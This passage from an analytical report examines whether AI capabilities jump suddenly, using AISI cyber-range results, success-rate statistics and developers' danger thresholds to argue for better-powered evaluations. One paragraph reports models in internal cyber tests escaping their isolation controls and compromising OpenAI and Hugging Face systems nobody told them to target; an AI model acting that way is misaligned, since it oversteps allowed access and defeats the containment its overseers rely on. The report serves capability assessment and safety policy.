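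Most reports of abilities appearing suddenly rest on a few well-known families of models. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) instead analyzed the scores of 1,186 models, ranging from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. After allowing for differences in design, it found no case in which scores stayed flat over a wide range of sizes and then jumped. Scores generally rose with size up to about 7 billion parameters and less predictably after that.

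In 2025, Sun and Wang added 4,569 models tested on six harder benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, and Sun and Wang called the pattern "gradual emergent abilities". On the six harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters, and scores on three declined.

This is the broadest evidence for gradual progress, and it makes frequent sudden leaps in whole benchmarks unlikely. It conflicts less with Du and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they also found a gradual climb after the threshold. Sun and colleagues, for their part, report a roughly flat stretch, with MMLU scores not starting to rise until about 1.3 billion parameters.

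The method is also poorly suited to finding a jump. It fits smooth curves, which turn a sudden step into a slope. It plots scores against parameters alone, so if an ability appears at a certain loss, models trained on different amounts of text will acquire it at different sizes, which blurs the threshold. The sizes are unevenly spaced, with a fifth of the first 1,186 models between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters and the largest fifth spread between about 13 and 180 billion. More than half of the models belonged to the Llama family, and 63% were fine-tuned versions of existing models, so they provide far fewer than 1,186 independent tests.

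The later data are also limited in range. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the second version of the leaderboard covered only open models and stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

Benchmark averages can hide jumps even when the data are perfect. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions, each with a threshold size below which models always get it wrong and above which they always get it right. If the thresholds are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the average rises one point at a time, in a nearly straight line on that scale, even though performance on each question jumps suddenly. An attacker who needs one particular ability could likewise gain it suddenly while the average rises gradually.

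### When a jump counts as real

A jump is in the model and not in the measurement if it still appears when researchers use a continuous score, train from different random starts, and test closely spaced model sizes. Each condition rules out a different explanation for the jump.

A continuous score rules out the effect of a pass mark if it measures the ability in question. Token edit distance may not measure arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, so that only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. Testers also need to know what score a guess would get, as the Brier scores on MMLU show.

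Training a model several times from different random starts shows whether the jump is due to its size or to one lucky run. Ten runs would almost always include both successes and failures if half of all runs acquire the ability, but would probably include no successes if only one in twenty does.

Testing models that are close in size shows how much larger a model must get for the rise to occur. The gap between model sizes in the GPT-3 family is too wide to show this. If each model were twice as large as the last, a rise that needs a ninefold increase in size would be spread over about three doublings.

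| Study | Continuous score | Several runs per size | Spacing of sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Yes, for exam questions | No | Three main sizes, with many saved copies | A bend at a loss of about 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | 80 to 250 | Close for the smallest models | Sudden for one run, mostly gradual on average |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Yes | 10 | About two to three times apart | Sudden during training, earlier in larger models |
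| Wu and Lo | Yes | No | 56 models of mixed origin | Steep rises on MMLU and arithmetic |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Many models, unevenly spaced | Gradual |

The studies that come closest to meeting all three conditions used very small models. In them, a single model can acquire a narrow skill suddenly, but the chance or timing of this usually changes gradually with size. Nobody has run such a test on a leading model, where even a second training run would be extremely expensive.

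### From exam questions to attacks

None of these experiments involved a harmful task. They used exam questions, arithmetic, grammar and simple patterns, most of which need one short answer. A long attack on a network draws on many skills. Progress may be gradual if a model learns these skills at different times and can partly make up for the ones it lacks, but completed attacks may appear suddenly if it learns an essential skill last.

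Ability can also change while scale stays the same. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters went from almost universal failure to the level of guessing or better when MMLU questions made up a larger share of its training mixture. If Gu and colleagues' thresholds also hold for large models, a modest increase in the share of specialist text could give a model knowledge it previously lacked altogether. Keeping dangerous material below the threshold could then be an effective way to prevent a model from learning it.

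A new tool can make a model more capable without more training. If a model keeps failing at a step because it can't run a program to check its work, letting it run one could make that step easy the same day. On a graph of ability against scale, the result with the tool would be directly above the result without it, and no trend drawn through smaller models would have predicted the gap.

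## What cyber-attack tests have shown, model by model

AISI's cyber ranges provide the best public record of how a harmful ability has grown. On one of them, called The Last Ones, testers record how far each attempt gets as well as whether it succeeds.

The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network's weaknesses as arranged in a sequential chain. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to McFadyen and colleagues. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

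### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

| Model | Date | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | not tested | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | later in 2026 | – | – | 6 of 10 |

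The averages for 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models. Most of the other figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart that The Decoder reproduced. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10, but AISI later reported 3 of 10.

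Before Mythos Preview, AISI had given six models a total of 40 runs with the full 100 million tokens, and none had finished. The completion rate then jumped from zero to 30%. The average number of steps completed at the smaller budget climbed from about 2 to 10 over 18 months, which showed that models were getting further into the network.

But the average number of steps also rose faster in April. The larger budget raised Opus 4.6's average by about 60%, so the earlier gain of eight steps is equivalent to roughly 13 at that budget, or 0.7 steps a month. Mythos Preview then added six steps in two months, or three a month. These averages are rough, since Mythos Preview's ten runs varied enough to leave a standard error of at least two steps. Still, GPT-5.5 averaged about the same over its own ten runs.

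Much of that gain came from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the completed runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

The steps also differ in how long they would take a human expert. The best run by any of the seven earlier models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work that *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated for the whole attack. (AISI's later estimate is 20 hours.) Those 22 steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. The run therefore completed about two thirds of the steps but less than half the work, so the step count overstates how close it came to finishing.

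### What ten attempts can establish

The 95% confidence interval for the per-attempt success rate is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be equally good, because two identical models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

Even the rise from zero is uncertain if one compares only Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. If the two models had the same success rate and three successes between them, all three would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

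The evidence is much stronger when the models are pooled. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed none of their 20 full-budget runs (ten each), while GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview completed 12 of 30. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all 12 completions falling among the newer models would be only about 1 in 1,400. So completions did become more common in spring 2026, but the figures can't show whether the completion rate rose from zero or from something like 5%.

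More runs of the older model, Opus 4.6, would help and might be affordable. AISI puts the cost of a run with 100 million tokens at about $85 at advertised prices, far below the $3,000 to $5,000 that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated for recent leading models. A hundred runs would then cost about $8,500. If the model's true success rate were 5%, at least one of those runs would almost certainly succeed. If all of them failed, the upper bound on that rate would fall to 3%.

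### A jump between two versions of the same model

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Of the seven models compared, the most recent averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the office-network part of the range.

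AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". This is a problem for anyone who tests a model once and relies on the result. However, ten attempts are too few to rule out that the earlier version also had a modest success rate.

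Testing checkpoints, the many versions of a model that a developer saves during training, could also help settle whether these rises are sudden. A tester could run the same range on a series of closely spaced checkpoints instead of waiting for the next product. Nine failures followed by a success rate of 60% would suggest a sudden rise, whereas a smooth climb across all ten checkpoints would suggest a gradual one.

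### Cyber time horizons

AISI also has a longer record of results on narrow cyber tasks, which each test a particular skill in a self-contained setting and don't involve long attacks. It compares models' success on these tasks with the time an expert would need, much as METR does for software. Models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and according to AISI they first completed expert-level ones in 2025, no earlier than April. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks.

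The time horizon here is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI first estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. Its revised estimate is 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. When any single model was left out, the revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

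Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend line, and AISI was right not to choose between an isolated break and a new, faster trend. Both models appeared in April, so they are close to a single observation for a trend over time. Their results are consistent with either a one-time jump in April or faster growth starting that month.

It is also unclear how far above the line they were, because the tasks had become too easy to show the limits of their ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours, the longest of which is 12 hours, on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. The human times were also a weak point, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

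METR's software tasks give a partial check. AISI calculated that the doubling time in METR's data is 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The change might have been bigger if the model had been as exceptional at general software work as it was at AISI's cyber tasks, though a single new point rarely moves a fitted trend much.

AISI later estimated even shorter doubling times, of two to three months, at the same token limit for models released over the previous year. These estimates favour a new trend over a one-time jump, but not decisively, because a one-time jump in the middle of the year would also make that year's average growth look fast.

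By July, AISI was describing the April results as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Performance jumped on short tasks as well as on the ranges, so the increase can't come entirely from small gains multiplying along a chain of 32 steps.

### Zero Energy

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and the designers planted no route through it, so a model has to find an unintended way to take over the network.

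| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it gives no information about human attackers.

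According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It still scored zero on Zero Energy. The two ranges leave a gap in difficulty between them, because The Last Ones, the older range, is becoming too easy to rank the best models, while Zero Energy was too hard for every model AISI had tried on it before GPT-6 Astra.

Like the disabled safeguards and the absence of a security team, a configuration mistake limits what the result shows. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but according to AISI, as reported by Thesis9, they in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold inside. The successes are therefore not evidence that a model could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test models separately with and without this foothold. If GPT-5.6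 Sol had the same access, the mistake can't explain why it failed and the others succeeded.

Irregular was more guarded about GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, the model solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, but it failed against fully hardened targets. AISI, however, thinks its own results support OpenAI's decision to put the model in the company's highest risk category for cyber-attacks. Testers evidently use "hardened" for a wide range of networks.

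The NCSC judged this a "major step change" but warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably get into any well-protected organisation, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards, and expected that defenders could detect such attacks.

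The NCSC also expects freely downloadable models to reach a comparable level during 2027, because they have been trailing the leaders by four to six months. That forecast assumes that whatever produced the jump will spread at the usual pace. AISI had been unwilling to assume this for the April jump. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model AISI had tested by July, kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled.

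### Can chained steps account for the record?

The Last Ones is a chain of steps, so the formula q^L from the discussion of all-or-nothing scoring gives a testable prediction of how often a model should finish it. If every step is equally reliable and the first failure ends a run, the reliability per step can be calculated from the average number of steps completed, and the expected finish rate follows from that reliability.

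| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps observed | 16 | 22 |
| Reliability per step this implies | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Completions predicted | 22% | 46% |
| Completions observed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps in failed runs, predicted | 12 | 13 |
| Average steps in failed runs, observed | 16 | 18 |

The simple chain gets the broad pattern right. Halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, turns occasional success into a nearly even chance. But the chain predicts too many completions for both models, and it has failed runs ending earlier than they did. Neither shortfall in completions is conclusive, since under the chain Opus 4.6 would fail all ten runs 9% of the time and Mythos Preview would finish three or fewer 25% of the time. But both suggest an obstacle somewhere in the second half of the attack.

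That obstacle could be one or more difficult steps, as the longer human times for the last ten steps suggest, or it could be the token limit. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so some unfinished runs may have been slow rather than stuck. Either cause would make failures cluster in the second half, so average step counts can't show which one was responsible. Even the full path of a run may not show why a model stalled. AISI notes that the model may lack the cyber skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

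Whatever the obstacle was, improvement also got faster. By the same simple formula, the failure rate per step at 10 million tokens fell from 37% for GPT-4o to about 9% for Opus 4.6, halving roughly every nine months. It then halved again in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Chained steps can explain why the faster improvement looked so dramatic in the completion rate, but not why improvement sped up.

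The formula is of little use for Zero Energy because the test has no planted route, and so no fixed list of steps to count. A model that fails may have been one idea away from success or far from it.

### Growth that the tests could not see

Growth in a success rate too low for the tests to detect is enough to explain the completions on The Last Ones. A model with a 5% success rate is more likely than not to fail ten attempts in a row. Going from 5% to 30% takes an eightfold gain in the odds of success, which is large for two months, but the starting rate is already above zero.

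The Zero Energy results are harder to reconcile with a small gap between the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had twelve attempts, like the other two models, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 implies a rate of at least 76%. The gap would be that small only if Sol's true rate were at the top of its range and Astra's at the bottom. With true rates of 10% and 90%, Sol would fail every attempt and Astra would succeed in every one, as AISI saw, about 9% of the time. With rates of 5% and 95%, this would happen about 31% of the time. The odds of success rise 81-fold in the first case and 361-fold in the second, so a single generation would bring roughly the increase that the tenfold series produces in two to two and a half.

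The median times suggest that a time limit could also have hidden steady progress. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, although both had a success rate of 100%. If GPT-6 Astra had been faster than GPT-5.6 Sol by the same factor, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed about 118 hours, or nearly five days, for a typical success. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. With a similar limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would have run out of time in most of its attempts. This calculation rests on an assumed speedup, but AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and running it for longer would be a simple test.

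### Gaps between releases

The time between model releases explains little of the spring jump. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon should have grown by about a third in that time. AISI had also tested several other models shortly before, so there was no long gap between tests in which gradual growth could have gone unnoticed.

The luck of a single training run is not a good explanation either. Two companies trained Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 separately, and the models reached nearly the same level within weeks of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if each company had been lucky. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who also pointed to the models' similar scores, and to the lack of any catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release, as a reason to worry less about Mythos Preview.

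The gap between releases matters more for the autumn jump. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with GPT-6 Astra in between. The fastest estimate from AISI's data, a doubling every 40 to 50 days with large token budgets, implies that horizons grow five- to eightfold in four months. If the odds of success rise in proportion to the horizon, a model with a 10% chance on some fixed task would reach only 37% to 47%, well short of succeeding every time. But success on a single task can rise more steeply than the average over many tasks. Eightfold growth would take a model from 10% to 90% if the odds rose slightly faster than the square of the horizon. So very fast but steady progress could have produced the result, if success on the task rises steeply enough with the horizon.

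### A change in how the models worked

AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. The models treated the network as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This qualitative finding is the strongest evidence in the record that something other than reliability changed.

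The evidence from the Astra models' research is also hard to weigh. The earlier ranges contained a planted route, so a model could finish them with known methods and had little reason to do research. Earlier models may therefore have been able to do research without showing it. The most useful comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network. If it never formed a hypothesis worth testing, the Astra models did something new. If it did so in some runs but gave up too soon or tested its ideas badly, research may be another task made up of steps that models had been getting better at for some time.

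To find out whether GPT-6 Astra improved at one thing or many, testers could count how often each model proposes an explanation, checks it and changes course. They could also give GPT-5.6 Sol one of the Astra models' early findings and see whether it can finish from there. If it usually can, it mainly lacked that finding. If it still fails at several different points, GPT-6 Astra must have improved at many things at once.

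## Deciding when a model counts as dangerous

Whether a given success rate per attempt (p) is dangerous depends on how many people will use the model to attack and how often they will try. The expected number of successful attacks is

expected successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × p

Suppose 1,000 attackers make 20 attempts each. If each attempt with one model has a 0.1% chance of success, they succeed 20 times on average. With a second model, whose chance is 0.001%, the average is 0.2, and there is about an 18% chance that anyone succeeds at all. A ten-attempt test would rarely tell the two models apart, because it would record no successes 99% of the time for the first and 99.99% of the time for the second.

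If attempts tend to fail together, the average is still right, but the outcomes vary more. If all 1,000 attackers rely on the same software flaw, an average of 20 successes could mean a one-in-five chance of 100 successes and a four-in-five chance of none.

The number of attackers also depends on p. After a tenfold rise in p, an attacker needs on average a tenth as many attempts per success, which may attract people who previously had no reason to try. If the number of attackers then doubled and each made twice as many attempts, expected successes would rise fortyfold. Some attackers would have succeeded without the model, though, so the model's effect on harm depends on how much it raises p above what they could manage alone. In the biology trial with 153 beginners, that difference was too small to detect.

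Attempts don't always need a human attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. For this kind of risk, a developer has to count its own test runs as attempts.

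### Why one cut-off can't cover every harm

Multiplying expected successes by the damage from each success gives the expected damage. An official who will tolerate a certain amount of expected damage can turn this round to find the cut-off for p:

cut-off = tolerated damage / (attackers × attempts per attacker × damage per success)

The following figures are invented, and the official tolerates $10 million of expected damage a year from each kind of harm.

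| Harm | Attackers | Attempts each | Damage per success | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a small firm | 1,000 | 20 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Shutdown of a large company | 100 | 20 | $20 million | 0.025% |
| Catastrophe | 10 | 2 | $100 billion | 0.0005% |

The cut-off for the catastrophe is 2,000 times lower than the one for petty theft, even though far fewer people attempt to cause a catastrophe. Applying a 1% cut-off to every harm would be much too lax for catastrophes, while applying 0.0005% would class almost any useful model as dangerous because of minor thefts.

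A tester can show that p is below 1% with about 300 failures in a row. Showing that it is below 0.0005% would take about 600,000, which is too many for laboratory work. Nobody knows the number of attackers well either, and a tenfold error in that number moves the cut-off tenfold. For the worst harms, a developer therefore has to argue from indirect evidence instead of simply measuring p and comparing it with a limit.

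### How Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one the automation of research. None is specifically about cyber-attacks. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is called Critical. The table paraphrases the Critical level for cyber-attacks and three of Anthropic's thresholds.

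| Threshold | When it applies | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keeps up existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | With the model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Applies protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats early |
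| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress | Logs and monitors all critical AI development, and takes on ambitious security projects |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance | Requires stronger safeguards and limits access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

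None of these definitions includes a success rate. "Significantly help" could describe a model that helps one beginner in ten build a working weapon, or one in a thousand, and those rates differ by a factor of 100 in the formula. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for analysis and arguments instead. This is reasonable when a direct test would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

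Some consequences are also more binding than others. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to its existing protections for the weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do. It only recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Earlier versions of the policy presented some of its current recommendations as firm commitments.

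OpenAI reached its Critical rating for Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, before it was certain, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which sets out tighter security for research systems and more monitoring of models' reasoning. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

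OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched the model in November. Two weeks later, AISI found that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models, Constantin reports. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected its hardest range to hold out "for a lot longer".

The ratings may well be right, but they depend on what "well-protected" means, because GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest range but not the fully hardened targets that Irregular used.

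"Cannot rule out" also needs a number to be a usable standard. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, because no test can rule out a very low success rate. A developer could state the success rate it can't rule out, such as 1% against a given kind of target. Outsiders could then check whether the developer applied the same standard to later models.

### The November judgement on biology

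For some time, Anthropic has found it hard to judge whether its models reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold.

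In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to work on two research scenarios. No team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the model often misjudged how original its ideas were and which technical details mattered.

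Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but he complains that nobody has said what higher number would have put it above. He describes the results as the kind of modest improvement each new model brings. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

He has good reason to doubt it. The estimated time saved rose about 1.8-fold between the two models, while the feasibility score stayed low. If poor judgement is the only thing holding the plans back, feasibility could stay low for several models and then rise quickly, as completions of an attack do when only one step is missing. The time saved would keep rising throughout, but without a trigger agreed beforehand, each increase would look modest. Four more 1.8-fold increases would bring the time saved to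 about 150 working days.

A better test would measure how much a plan's score depends on the model's judgement. Experts could correct each detail the model misjudges, and graders could score the corrected plans. High scores would mean that the model lacks little besides judgement, so it could be close to the threshold even if its unaided plans still score 3 out of 10. Low scores would mean that several obstacles remain.

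Such exercises also have too few participants to measure a low success rate, though they can show what kinds of mistake a model makes. Even if each of 16 participants counted as a separate attempt and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, which is tens of thousands of times the cut-off for a catastrophe in the invented table. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the evidence for the previous model, criticises that evidence's dependence on labour-intensive tests.

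### How much warning a test can give

A test gives useful warning if it detects an ability some time before the ability becomes dangerous. Let p_min be the lowest success rate the test can reliably detect, p* the rate at which the model counts as dangerous, and g the number of tenfold steps by which p rises in each generation. Then

warning time in generations = (log₁₀ p* − log₁₀ p_min) / g

With n attempts, a test has a 95% chance of at least one success when p is about 3/n, so

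warning time ≈ log₁₀(n × p* / 3) / g

If p rises tenfold with each generation (g = 1), the warning times are as follows.

| Attempts | Lowest rate reliably detected | Warning if 10% is dangerous | Warning if 0.1% is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | none | none |
| 100 | 3% | 0.5 generations | none |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

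Ten attempts give no reliable warning for either threshold, because the model can become dangerous before it is likely to succeed even once in the test. If p rises tenfold per generation, each tenfold increase in attempts adds one generation of warning. The same increase adds two generations if p rises about threefold per generation, and half a generation if p rises a hundredfold, as the odds may have done between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range.

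Because models arrive one at a time, a warning time of half a generation often means no warning. With 100 attempts and a 10% threshold, a warning requires some model to have a success rate between 3% and 10%. If each model's success rate is ten times the previous model's, there is about a 48% chance that no model falls in that range.

The formula assumes steady growth. With 3,000 attempts per generation, testers would probably detect the ability in the tenfold series two generations before its success rate reaches 9%. If the series followed a Gompertz curve instead of a logistic one, testers would get at most one generation of warning. They would get no warning of an ability that depends on a step the model can't do at all.

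Testers can get more warning from the same number of attempts by measuring partial progress or giving the model hints, since both make a weak ability easier to detect. The warning a developer needs depends on how long safeguards take to build. If they take six months and a new generation arrives every four months, the developer needs one and a half generations of warning. In the tenfold series, getting that much warning takes about 1,000 attempts if the threshold is 10% and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

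### What a safety margin does

A developer can also set its threshold for acting below the level it considers dangerous. If the success rate rises tenfold with each generation, acting at 1% when 10% is dangerous gives the developer one extra generation of warning. But the test must then be able to detect a 1% rate, which takes about 300 attempts instead of 30. Setting the threshold below the lowest rate the test can detect gives no further warning.

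A margin also has to allow for errors in the test. In AISI's hypothetical example, testing with too small a token budget understates the success rate sixfold. That error would use up more than half of a tenfold margin before the next model arrived.

Anthropic once had an explicit margin, a sixfold buffer in scale. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

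The protection a sixfold buffer gives depends on how steeply the ability rises with scale. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and its log-odds of success rise linearly with the log of scale. With a slope of 1, a sixfold increase in scale raises the success rate to 0.6%. With a slope of 4, it raises it to 56%. A buffer that is large enough for one ability could therefore be far too small for another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists possible sudden changes in relevant abilities with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

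A developer can also gain time by acting on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November with its threshold for automated research. The company first published its view that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold. A day later, it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only after it happened.

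Only this threshold has a clear number, a twofold acceleration, and people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than twofold. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so decisions near the threshold have to depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

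Outsiders also can't easily check forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

### What a useful test report would contain

Readers learn almost nothing from the statement "The model did not complete the attack." Adding a few figures, most of which testers already have, makes the result far more informative. Claude Opus 4.6's result on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, is an example.

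| Item | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts | 0 of 10 |
| Token budget per attempt | 100 million |
| Partial progress | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Highest plausible success rate (95%) | 26% |
| Cost per attempt | about $85 |
| Lowest plausible cost per success | about $330 |

The last figure is the cost of an attempt divided by the highest plausible success rate. Ten failures don't rule out a successful attack for a few hundred dollars, and readers couldn't tell this from a success rate of zero alone. A hundred failures would raise the figure to nearly $2,900.

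The report should also give the same figures for earlier models, tested with the same budget, to show the trend. It should state whether safeguards were on, where failed attempts stopped, and what result, chosen before the test, would have changed the developer's decision. A developer might tune a model or a test to stay just under a published threshold, but without a threshold set in advance, it can find every result acceptable.

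### Should a low but growing rate count?

People who favour early thresholds argue that developers who wait for a high success rate lose the most useful warning time, because a low rate can already produce many successes and may be growing fast. Developers also can't recall a model once they have released it for download.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes the main obstacles to making a weapon. It notes that Anthropic introduced protections for both known and novel weapons with Mythos 5, although it judged the model to meet only the threshold for known ones. Such decisions already happen below the formal threshold, so the proposal would mainly make them more predictable. Anthropic has suggested that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might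 be sensible for automated research.

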